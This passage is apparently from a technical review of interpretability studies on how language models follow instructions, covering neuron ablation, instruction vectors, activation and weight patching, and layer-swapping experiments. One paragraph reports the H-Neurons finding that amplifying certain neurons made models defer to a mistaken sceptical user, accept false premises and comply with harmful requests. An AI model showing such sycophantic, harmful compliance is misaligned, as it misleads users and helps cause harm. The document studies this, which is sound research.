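A small example based on theirs shows how two changes can interact. Suppose one unit passes the number 1 to two later units, and the model's output is the product of those two, which is 1. Adding 1 to the first unit makes both later units 2, so the output rises by 3, to 4. Adding 1 to just one of the later units gives 2 × 1 = 2, a rise of 1. Making both changes gives 3 × 2 = 6, a rise of 5, although the separate rises add up to 4. A ranking of neurons by their separate effects would leave out the extra 1.

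These results are strong evidence that a few neurons can be enough, but the model may not normally depend on them. The optimiser can push a neuron well beyond its usual response to the examples, and other sets of neurons might work too, as with attention heads. The method also starts from worked examples, and Davidson and colleagues found that models use partly different attention heads for written instructions.

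### Neurons shared with copying

The neurons for one task often turned out to serve another. When Ernst and colleagues applied the 32 neurons for the past tense (*teach* → *taught*) while Qwen answered an ordinary question about an author's books, the model kept repeating that it had started reading the book. They suspected that turning a verb into the past tense involves copying the input as well as changing it. So they ran the search on a task of pure copying, this time for 2,048 neurons, and found that 23 of the 32 were among them. By chance one would expect fewer than one. They then tried the two groups separately:

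| Neurons changed in Qwen 3 8B | Accuracy on past tense | Accuracy on copying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% |
| All 32 | 85% | 65% |
| The 23 shared with copying | 3% | 92% |
| The other 9 | 37% | 27% |

(The two tests use different words, so a row can add up to more than 100%.)

The 23 shared neurons make the model copy, and alone they almost never produce a past tense. The other nine produce one far more often, but still much less often than the full set of 32. When the researchers started from 16 neurons instead, the ones not shared with copying reached only 1% alone, while all 16 together reached 84%. Translating into French gave a similar result in Llama. Of 16 neurons, 11 were shared with copying, and the other five reached 25% alone, compared with 80% for the full set.

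Ernst and colleagues call the nine neurons "specific", meaning only that they were not among the 2,048 for copying. The nine might also help with plurals or French, so one would have to test them on many other tasks before calling them past-tense neurons.

They also searched for 256 neurons for each of many concepts in Gemma 2 and grouped the concepts by the Jaccard overlap of their neurons. In the 2B model, most of the legal concepts were grouped together, as were phrases that express comparisons. The groups in the 9B model were less coherent, and one contains both past-tense verbs and real estate. This is a better use of Jaccard overlap than SPARCOM's, since the search selected these neurons for their effect on the model's predictions. But related concepts also share vocabulary, so the overlap may still mostly reflect shared words.

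### Three neurons that break everything

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that switching off seven neurons in Llama 3.3 70B reduced its IFEval score from 46.6% to zero, whereas switching off random neurons had little effect. The model's scores on six other benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions, also fell to zero, so the seven neurons do not seem to serve instructions in particular.

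Qin and colleagues looked for such neurons by adding random noise to a model's input 100 times and ranking the neurons by how much their activations changed. Starting from the top of the ranking, they then set one more neuron to zero at a time until the model's perplexity on a short text had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A model that always guesses among ten equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 10. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this took 3 to 45 neurons. Most of them belong to the matrix that writes an MLP's output to the residual stream.

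Masking up to 1,000 neurons did much less damage when the researchers picked them at random, by activation size or by gradient. Neurons in the earlier matrices of the MLP were also less critical, though masking many of them still did damage. In Llama 3.2 3B, masking the top 100 raised perplexity only from 13.5 to 16.5, but masking the top 1,000 raised it to 498.

The critical neurons were the same for texts of different kinds and in different languages, and they remained critical after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This suggests that models need them to process any text, and that instruction tuning doesn't create them. These models scored zero on MMLU-Pro as well as on IFEval. Guessing would score about 10% on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test whose questions usually have ten options, so the models had evidently stopped giving usable answers. Their zero on IFEval is therefore not evidence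 that the neurons serve instructions in particular.

Some of the damage probably comes from replacing the neurons' values with zeros. Masking the seven neurons in Llama 3.3 70B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.4 to 3.9 million. Llama 3 models choose from about 128,000 tokens, so giving every token equal probability would produce a perplexity of about 128,000. The masked model did far worse, so it must have given the right tokens extremely low probabilities. This can be explained by a misleading replacement value but not by lost information alone. Qin and colleagues got the same results when they repeated some of the tests with more precise arithmetic, which rules out rounding errors. Mean ablation, which replaces each neuron's value with its average, would show how much of the collapse remains without the zeros.

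The collapse was also sudden. Masking any three of Llama 3.2 1B's four critical neurons raised the model's perplexity from 17.9 to at most 24.9, but masking all four raised it to 1.6 million. As with attention heads, ablating these neurons one at a time would have hidden their importance.

### What a claim of specificity needs

Random neurons used as a control should match the chosen neurons in number and layer, because Qin and colleagues' results show that damage depends heavily on where a neuron is. Ideally, the two groups should also be about equally active, and the experimenter should replace their activations in the same way.

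Random neurons alone are a weak control, however. If a model has seven vital neurons among a million, a random 1,000 will include 0.007 of them on average. Disabling the random set will almost always look harmless, so a set that happens to contain the vital seven will stand out, whatever those seven do. The experimenter therefore also has to measure unrelated abilities, such as predicting ordinary text or answering questions that set no constraint.

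Distinguishing the two senses of "instruction-specific" requires testing the same ablation on other instructions. The table below gives invented results, in percentage points lost, for neurons selected with prompts asking for JSON.

| Neurons ablated | JSON | Word limit | Ordinary questions | What the neurons may serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, same layers | 2 | 3 | 2 | Nothing in particular |
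| Chosen set, first case | 70 | 70 | 70 | The model as a whole |
| Chosen set, second case | 70 | 65 | 3 | Instructions in general |
| Chosen set, third case | 70 | 4 | 3 | JSON |

In the third case, the neurons might serve instructions to write JSON or JSON writing in general. To test this, one could give the ablated model a half-finished JSON file with no instruction and let it continue. If it can no longer do so, the neurons support a general ability that following the instruction depends on, and "JSON neurons" would be a better name for them.

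*H-Neurons* (2025) shows how further tests can change a neuron's label. The researchers trained a classifier to detect hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and identified a very small share of neurons whose activity was associated with them. Amplifying these neurons also made the models more likely to accept false premises, rely on misleading context, give way to a sceptical user and comply with harmful requests. The researchers concluded that the neurons promote excessive compliance and that hallucination is one result of it.

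Such neurons may underlie a general tendency to do what a prompt asks. But a model could defer to a user who is wrong without keeping to a ten-word limit, and vice versa. Scaling the same neurons and measuring the model's scores on IFEval and a test of ordinary knowledge would show whether the tendency extends to constraints.

Scaling neurons down has another advantage over switching them off. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026) reports that switching neurons off completely can give misleading results because the rest of the model compensates, whereas scaling them down made accuracy on the target task fall steadily. An experimenter could scale the JSON neurons to, say, 75%, 50% and 25% of their normal activation and measure compliance at each level. If the neurons serve JSON in particular, compliance with JSON instructions should fall well before compliance with word limits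 or performance on ordinary questions.

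## Where in the network does shared processing give way to task-specific processing?

Both sides of the disagreement about instruction-following could be partly right. A model might use the same early components to represent what any instruction asks for, and that representation might determine which later components carry out the instruction. Given the word "hot" and the instruction "state its antonym", the early components would represent the instruction as one vector, and later components that retrieve opposites would respond to that vector. Given "state its comparative form", the same early components would produce a different vector, and other late components would turn "hot" into "hotter".

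This view would reconcile the shared heads in Nam and colleagues' experiments with the lack of a common direction in Rocchetti and Ferrara's, because the same heads can write a different vector for each task. If it is correct, ablating early components should impair the model's ability to follow most instructions, ablating late ones should affect only a few, and replacing one instruction's representation with another's should make the model do the other task.

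### An instruction in one vector

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) looked for such a representation at the last token of the instruction, which is usually a full stop. At that point, the model has read the whole instruction but not the word it applies to. They call the residual stream at this token the instruction vector.

The study covered OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters at three stages of training: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on sample responses, and the model after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

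The main tasks come in pairs that share the same queries. Given an adjective, the model must produce either its comparative form or an antonym, depending on the instruction. Given an animal, the model must state either the animal's typical colour or whether it can fly. Four more tasks, including recognising sarcasm and counting objects, come from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests.

To test an instruction vector, the researchers ran the model on an instruction and a query, such as "hot", and saved the vector at the instruction's last token. They then ran the query with only a filler token before it, and replaced the filler's vector with the saved one at one or two layers. The second run contained no other information about what to do with "hot", so any improvement must come from the copied vector.

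The table gives the largest average improvement in the correct answer's reciprocal rank from any single layer or pair of layers in the 1B models. The reciprocal rank is 1 if the correct answer is the model's first choice, 0.5 if it is the second and 0.1 if it is the tenth.

| Task | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Antonym | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Colour | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
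| Can it fly? | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

These gains are modest, since a gain of 0.14 would move an answer from tenth place to about fourth. The vector contains some information about the task, but on average it is a poor substitute for the instruction. On the BIG-bench tasks, no patch improved the average reciprocal rank by more than 0.01 in either of the tuned 1B models.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues claim that a base model can form instruction vectors, but that these vectors can select how the model processes the query only after instruction tuning. The table doesn't support the second claim. The 1B base model could use its vectors without tuning, and it gained at least as much from them as the tuned models did on all four tasks. Among the 7B models, the tuned versions gained more, so tuning may make the vectors more effective in larger models.

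The researchers also collected 200 rewordings of each instruction and trained a linear probe to identify the task from the instruction vector. The probe was over 98% accurate for all eight tasks, in both base and tuned models. However, an instruction about antonyms uses different words from one about animals, no matter how each is phrased, and the probe may have relied on those words. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the vector represents what the model has to do.

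### Before the query or just before the answer?

Bigoulaeva and colleagues describe instruction processing as "eager" rather than just-in-time, because an instruction vector exists before the model processes the query. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found mostly just-in-time processing when models learn a task from examples.

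Researchers gave base Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, lists of worked question-and-answer examples. They then copied the activation vector at one formatting token, such as "Q", "A" or a colon, onto the same token in a prompt that contained only a query. The vector from the last colon, immediately before the answer, made the models perform most of the simple tasks. Vectors from the other formatting tokens gave near-zero accuracy on most tasks. Yet a linear probe could identify the task almost perfectly from any of these tokens once the model had read at least one full example.

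A model can therefore represent its current task at positions where copying its activations has almost no effect. A probe that identifies the instruction with 98% accuracy could be detecting one of these inactive representations.

The two studies are compatible because they used different prompts and measures of success. One used examples, which convey a task gradually, and the other used instructions, which state it outright. Li and colleagues counted only correct answers, while Bigoulaeva and colleagues counted any rise in the correct answer's rank. A vector that moved every correct answer from tenth place to fourth would therefore score zero on Li and colleagues' measure but count as a success on the other. A model could form a partial representation of the task at the end of the instruction and complete it just before answering. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues partly restored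 the task by copying vectors from the colon after "Q", which comes before the query, onto the last colon.

The copied vectors often had only a brief effect. When each word in the query called for a different task, the vector from the last colon supported only the first answer, and the models formed representations of the later tasks at the commas between answers. When the whole output involved one task, such as reordering a list, a single vector could sometimes support all of it.

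The method failed on two tasks, which were counting the colours and counting the fruits among three words. Even with 32 examples, the copied vector recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave. Li and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of intermediate results in such tasks, which a single vector may be unable to set up. Keeping to a word limit also involves counting, so a vector that represents the limit may not be enough to make a model follow it.

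### Two layers together

Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that copying an instruction vector at two layers often helps more than the two separate effects would suggest. They call this superadditivity:

effect of both layers ≥ effect of the first + effect of the second

Suppose copying the vector raises the reciprocal rank by 0.02 at layer 4 alone, by 0.03 at layer 8 alone, and by 0.17 at both layers together. Someone who tested one layer at a time would credit the two layers with 0.05 and miss the other 0.12. Both layers would rank low on a list of important components, although copying the vector at both produces most of the effect it can have. This could happen if processing the query's tokens requires information from the instruction in an early layer and again in a later one.

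The published averages support superadditivity in some cases and contradict it in others:

| 1B model and task | Layers | First alone | Second alone | Sum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, can it fly? | 4 and 8 | At most 0.05 | At most 0.05 | At most 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Base, colour | 6 and 7 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| DPO, antonym | 0 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

The first row gives limits because layers 4 and 8 are not in the paper's list of the ten best results, the lowest of which is 0.05. In the last row, copying the vector at both layers worked less well than copying it at either layer alone.

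Bigoulaeva and colleagues nevertheless report that the inequality holds significantly for all models and tasks. For each of the ten best combinations, they recorded whether each of 100 prompts satisfied the inequality and ran a t-test on the results. If 99 prompts satisfied it, comparing that share with one half would give a t-value of 49. The published tables contain −4,901, which is the t-value for comparing 0.99 with 50 instead of 0.5. If they made this error throughout, their t-values imply that the pair in the first row of the table satisfied the inequality on 57 of 100 prompts and the pair in the second row on 44, neither of which differs significantly from half.

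The inequality is also easy to satisfy without any interaction. A prompt on which no patch has an effect satisfies it, because 0 = 0 + 0. Many pairs that include the last layer also satisfy it. Changing the filler's vector at the last layer can't affect the answer, because no later layer can carry the change to the position where the model answers, so the joint effect equals the effect of the other layer. Such pairs appear repeatedly among the ten best.

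Reciprocal rank can make the joint effect of two patches larger than the sum of their separate effects, even when the patches don't interact. If each patch adds the same amount to the correct answer's score and both together add twice that amount, one patch might move the answer from 20th place to 10th, and both might move it to 2nd. The reciprocal rank then rises by 0.05 with one patch and by 0.45 with both. The measure can also hide an interaction. If either patch alone moves the answer from second place to first, the gain is 0.5 with one patch or both, because the answer can't rank higher than first.

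Logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities, are better suited to testing whether the effects of copying the vector at two layers add up. But for some pairs of layers, the combined effect on logits was again far smaller than the sum of the separate effects. On a BIG-bench task that asks whether an indirect reply means yes or no, copying the vector at layer 0 of the base 1B model raised the correct answer's logit by 0.93, and copying it at layer 1 raised it by 0.98. Copying it at both layers raised it by only 1.02.

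In any case, there is little reason to expect the effects of the two patches to simply add up in this experiment. Each patch replaces the filler's whole vector, so the later patch erases whatever remains there of the earlier one. The earlier patch can affect the output only through information that attention has already copied to other tokens. If the later patch restores information that has faded since the earlier one, the two will appear to reinforce each other even though they supply the same information.

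Some pairs of layers do seem to work together, and testing each layer alone would underestimate their effect. The evidence doesn't show that instruction vectors generally behave this way. Contrary to what the paper suggests, it also doesn't count against the idea that models represent instructions as directions, because later layers can respond non-linearly to directions that a linear probe can separate.

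### Tracing routes to the answer

To find out how a model uses its instruction vectors, Bigoulaeva and colleagues developed a method that doesn't alter the model. They run a prompt and hold every non-linear step at the values it took on that prompt. For example, if a neuron outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, they treat it as multiplying by 1 when its input is 3 and by 0 when its input is −2. They hold the attention weights and the rescaling between layers fixed in the same way. The remaining steps are all matrix multiplications, so the score of each possible answer becomes a sum over routes through the network. A route starts at one token's embedding, and at each layer it either goes through a particular head or stays at the same position.

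In a model with 16 layers of 16 heads, each layer offers 17 options, so there are about 5 × 10¹⁹ routes, far too many to list. The researchers therefore followed each head only to the token it attended to most, and in a second version to the top two. They kept a route if the correct answer was among the 100 tokens the route promoted most. Because this took so much computation, they did it only for the 1B models.

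These routes generally started at the last token of the instruction more often than at the other tokens examined. The main exception was the flying task, which has a two-sentence instruction, "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." In that task, the most routes started at the first full stop, where the main request is already complete. Bigoulaeva and colleagues take this as further evidence that models process an instruction as soon as they can.

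But a route that starts at a full stop starts with that token's embedding, which is the same in every prompt. If attention carries the meaning of "antonym" to the full stop and from there to the answer, the method counts that route as starting at "antonym". The instruction can still influence the routes that start at the full stop, because it affects the values that the researchers hold fixed. The number of these routes therefore only indirectly measures how much the model relies on the instruction vector.

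The researchers then recorded how often each head took part in a kept route from the last instruction token. The maps of active heads looked almost identical for comparatives, antonyms and colours in the first two layers, but differed in later layers. They conclude that a common circuit forms the instruction vector, which then acts as a "circuit selector" for the task.

The table of overlaps between active heads compares two versions of the tracing method on the same task, so it does not measure how many heads different tasks share. For antonyms in the SFT model, the Jaccard overlap between the two versions' sets of active heads was 0.81 in layers 0 and 1, 0.19 in layers 4 and 5, and 0.43 in layers 14 and 15. The evidence that different tasks share early heads is therefore mainly the visual similarity of the maps. The table also weakens the evidence for task-specific heads in later layers.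 Changing the tracing method can replace most of the active heads for a single task, so some of the differences between tasks may come from the method too.

The early similarity may have little to do with instructions, since the three prompts are almost identical until the last few words. Early heads might respond the same way to any sentence of that form. Tracing a similar sentence that gives no instruction, such as "Given an adjective, he felt lost.", would help show whether the shared heads process instructions or just text.

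Showing that the vector selects a circuit requires an intervention. An experimenter could insert the antonym vector while the model processes a prompt that asks for a comparative, then check whether the later heads switch to the antonym pattern and the answer changes from "hotter" to "cold". Ablating those heads should then harm antonyms but not comparatives.

### Moving weights from a tuned model to its base

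*Weight Patching* also proposes a sequence of stages, but its method looks for the weights that instruction tuning changed. A component's activation can matter because of what earlier components supplied, so the component itself may have learned nothing about instructions. To separate these cases, the researchers gave a base model and its tuned version the same prompt and copied one component's weights from the tuned model into the base model. For a neuron, they copied the weights that determine its activation and the vector it adds to the residual stream. For an attention head, they copied the query and output weights but not the key and value weights, which several heads share in some models.

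They measured success inside the model, using Stolfo and colleagues' averaging method to get one direction for each kind of instruction from the tuned model. They used the layer where adding this direction to the base model best restored compliance. The recovery score shows how far copying a component's weights closes the gap between the two models:

recovery = (similarity after copying − similarity in base model) / (similarity in tuned model − similarity in base model)

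Here, similarity means how closely the activation matches the instruction's direction. If similarity is 0.20 in the base model, 0.60 in the tuned model and 0.30 after copying one neuron's weights, that neuron's recovery score is 0.25.

The main experiments tested Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B on six of IFEval's 25 kinds of instruction: no commas, a title, multiple sections, quotation marks, highlighted sections and all capitals. When the researchers copied weights between the two models, the most important components were mainly neurons in early layers, but when they copied activations instead, the most important were mainly attention heads in middle layers.

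Ablations supported this difference, at least for the instruction to write in capitals. Ablating a few middle-layer heads sharply reduced compliance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little. Ablating the early neurons also reduced compliance, and restoring them recovered much more of it than restoring the heads did. Ablating a relatively small set of these neurons could make compliance collapse suddenly, although no single neuron accounted for the collapse. The effects of late neurons were closer to additive, and restoring them also recovered much of the behaviour.

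The researchers infer that early neurons supply information about the instruction, middle-layer heads gather and route it, and late neurons turn it into text. As further evidence for routing, they report that the critical heads attend much more to the instruction in the tuned model than in the base model.

They also traced which neurons feed the 20 most important heads and compared them with the neurons they had found by weight patching. The overlap averaged about 35% in each of the three models and was 54% to 57% for the best-matching head. Some overlap is expected, because both rankings multiply the change in a neuron's weights by its estimated effect on the same instruction direction. Tracing from a head differs only in that it counts just the part of the effect that passes through that head.

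The sequence of stages also partly reflects the method. The researchers treat components before the chosen layer as supplying the direction, and score them by similarity to it. They treat components after that layer as part of execution, and score them by how close the model's next-token probabilities come to those of the tuned model. Early weights also have an advantage because every later layer can respond to a change in them. Leaving out the key and value weights may make the heads look less able to restore the behaviour than they are.

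The recovery score assumes that each instruction has one average direction. If a model represented an instruction by several directions, or by a combination of layers, the score would measure only the part that lies along the average. The researchers also left out the other 19 kinds of instruction in IFEval because their directions were too weak for the analysis. Since they kept only the tasks for which they could find a single direction, the results can't show that instruction-following in general works that way.

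Neuron rankings add another source of uncertainty. Testing every neuron in the 13B model exactly took about 20 days of computing, whereas a gradient-based approximation took 28 seconds. The researchers used the approximation to choose candidate neurons. It agreed with the exact method on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the 3B model, but on only 49% in the 13B model.

A test of the model's output suggests that the scores identify something useful. The researchers merged two versions of Llama 2 13B, one tuned on code and one on instructions, using the scores to decide how much each component should take from each version. The merged model scored 54.0% on IFEval, compared with 40.3% after plain averaging. The version tuned on instructions scored only 35.5%, so merging must have done more than preserve its abilities. Repeating the merge with the scores shuffled among components would show how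 much of the gain depends on matching each score to the right component.

### Are the early components shared?

*Weight Patching* and *Patches of Nonlinearity* both report that processing happens in stages, but their findings differ on what different instructions share. *Patches of Nonlinearity* describes common early circuits followed by task-specific later ones. In *Weight Patching*, all six kinds of instruction showed a similar division of labour, but their most important heads and neurons overlapped little, and even the early neurons mostly helped with the instruction used to identify them.

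Both descriptions could be right, because weight patching detects only what tuning has changed. Suppose the base model already has general components for reading sentences, and tuning does not change them. Copying their weights between the two models then does nothing, so they score zero on recovery even if they are necessary for following every instruction. Tuning might then add specialised early neurons that connect what the model has read to a particular kind of response. One could test this by ablating the early heads that Bigoulaeva and colleagues identified and measuring compliance with all six kinds of instruction.

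### What late layers need from early ones

If early layers interpret an instruction and late layers carry it out, late layers from an instruction-tuned model should work less well on activations from a base model. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) tested this by combining the early layers of one model with the late layers of another. It used five pairs of base and tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and split each model about 60% of the way through its layers.

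For each prompt, Zhou found the first point at which the base and tuned models would produce different tokens. The measure is the logit of the tuned model's token minus that of the base model's token. Zhou then replaced the base model's late layers with the tuned model's, once after the base early layers and once after the tuned early layers.

| Early layers | Change in the measure from tuned late layers | How often this made the tuned model's token the top choice |
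|---|---|---|
| Base | +0.76 | 22.3% |
| Tuned | +2.44 | 51.3% |

When the early layers come from the base model, replacing the base late layers with tuned ones roughly doubles the odds of the tuned model's token over the base model's. When the early layers are also tuned, the same replacement multiplies those odds by about 11. The difference between the two effects, in log-odds, is 2.44 − 0.76 = 1.68, and it measures how much the late layers depend on what tuning changed earlier. It was positive in all five pairs of base and tuned models.

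Zhou checked whether the result arose because tuning had rotated the activations as a whole, but correcting for such a rotation left it almost unchanged. Late layers can also work well with activations from another model. On mathematical prompts, the late layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned for mathematics, raised the measure by 3.43 after the base model's early layers and by 3.28 after OpenMath2's own. A large change in late layers can therefore work without a matching change in earlier ones.

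Instruction tuning produced much more dependence, though not at every stage. Zhou compared versions of Tulu 3, which is also built on Llama 3.1 8B. The difference between the two effects was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning, 1.73 after preference training and 2.20 in the final version, which adds reinforcement learning. The difference was close to zero on the same general prompts in two models that Zhou had trained further on ordinary code or biomedical text. These models differ in their data as well as their training methods, so the figures don't isolate the effect of each stage.

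Zhou's controlled experiment comes closer to separating how a model reads a request from how it responds. Zhou trained pairs of models to give the same answers in four forms: plain text, JSON, XML or reversed text. One model in each pair received ordinary instructions, while the other received made-up codes for the forms, such as "::DAX::", which it had to learn. Both learned to comply almost perfectly.

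The late layers depended more on their own early layers for learned codes such as "::DAX::" than for plain-language requests such as "answer in JSON". The difference averaged 5.6 logits in Qwen3 4B and 4.2 in Llama 3.1 8B, and was positive in all six training runs. This makes sense if early layers interpret the request and late layers produce the form it calls for, because a base model's early layers can already interpret plain-language requests but not the codes.

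The results are less consistent in Llama, where the late layers of all three models trained on ordinary instructions worked better after the base model's early layers than after their own. Two of the three models trained on codes showed the same pattern more weakly. Zhou's interpretation explains why learning a code increases dependence, but not why the late layers would work better with the base model's activations.

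The experiment also doesn't show whether JSON and XML share early processing, because it compares base models with tuned ones, not one instruction with another. It doesn't locate a boundary between reading an instruction and carrying it out, either. When Zhou moved the split in the five original pairs, the average dependence was 1.67 at 40% of the way up, 1.80 at the midpoint, 1.15 at 80% and 0.34 when only the last layer came from the other model. The late layers therefore depended on earlier tuning at every split Zhou tried, with no sudden change that would mark a boundary.
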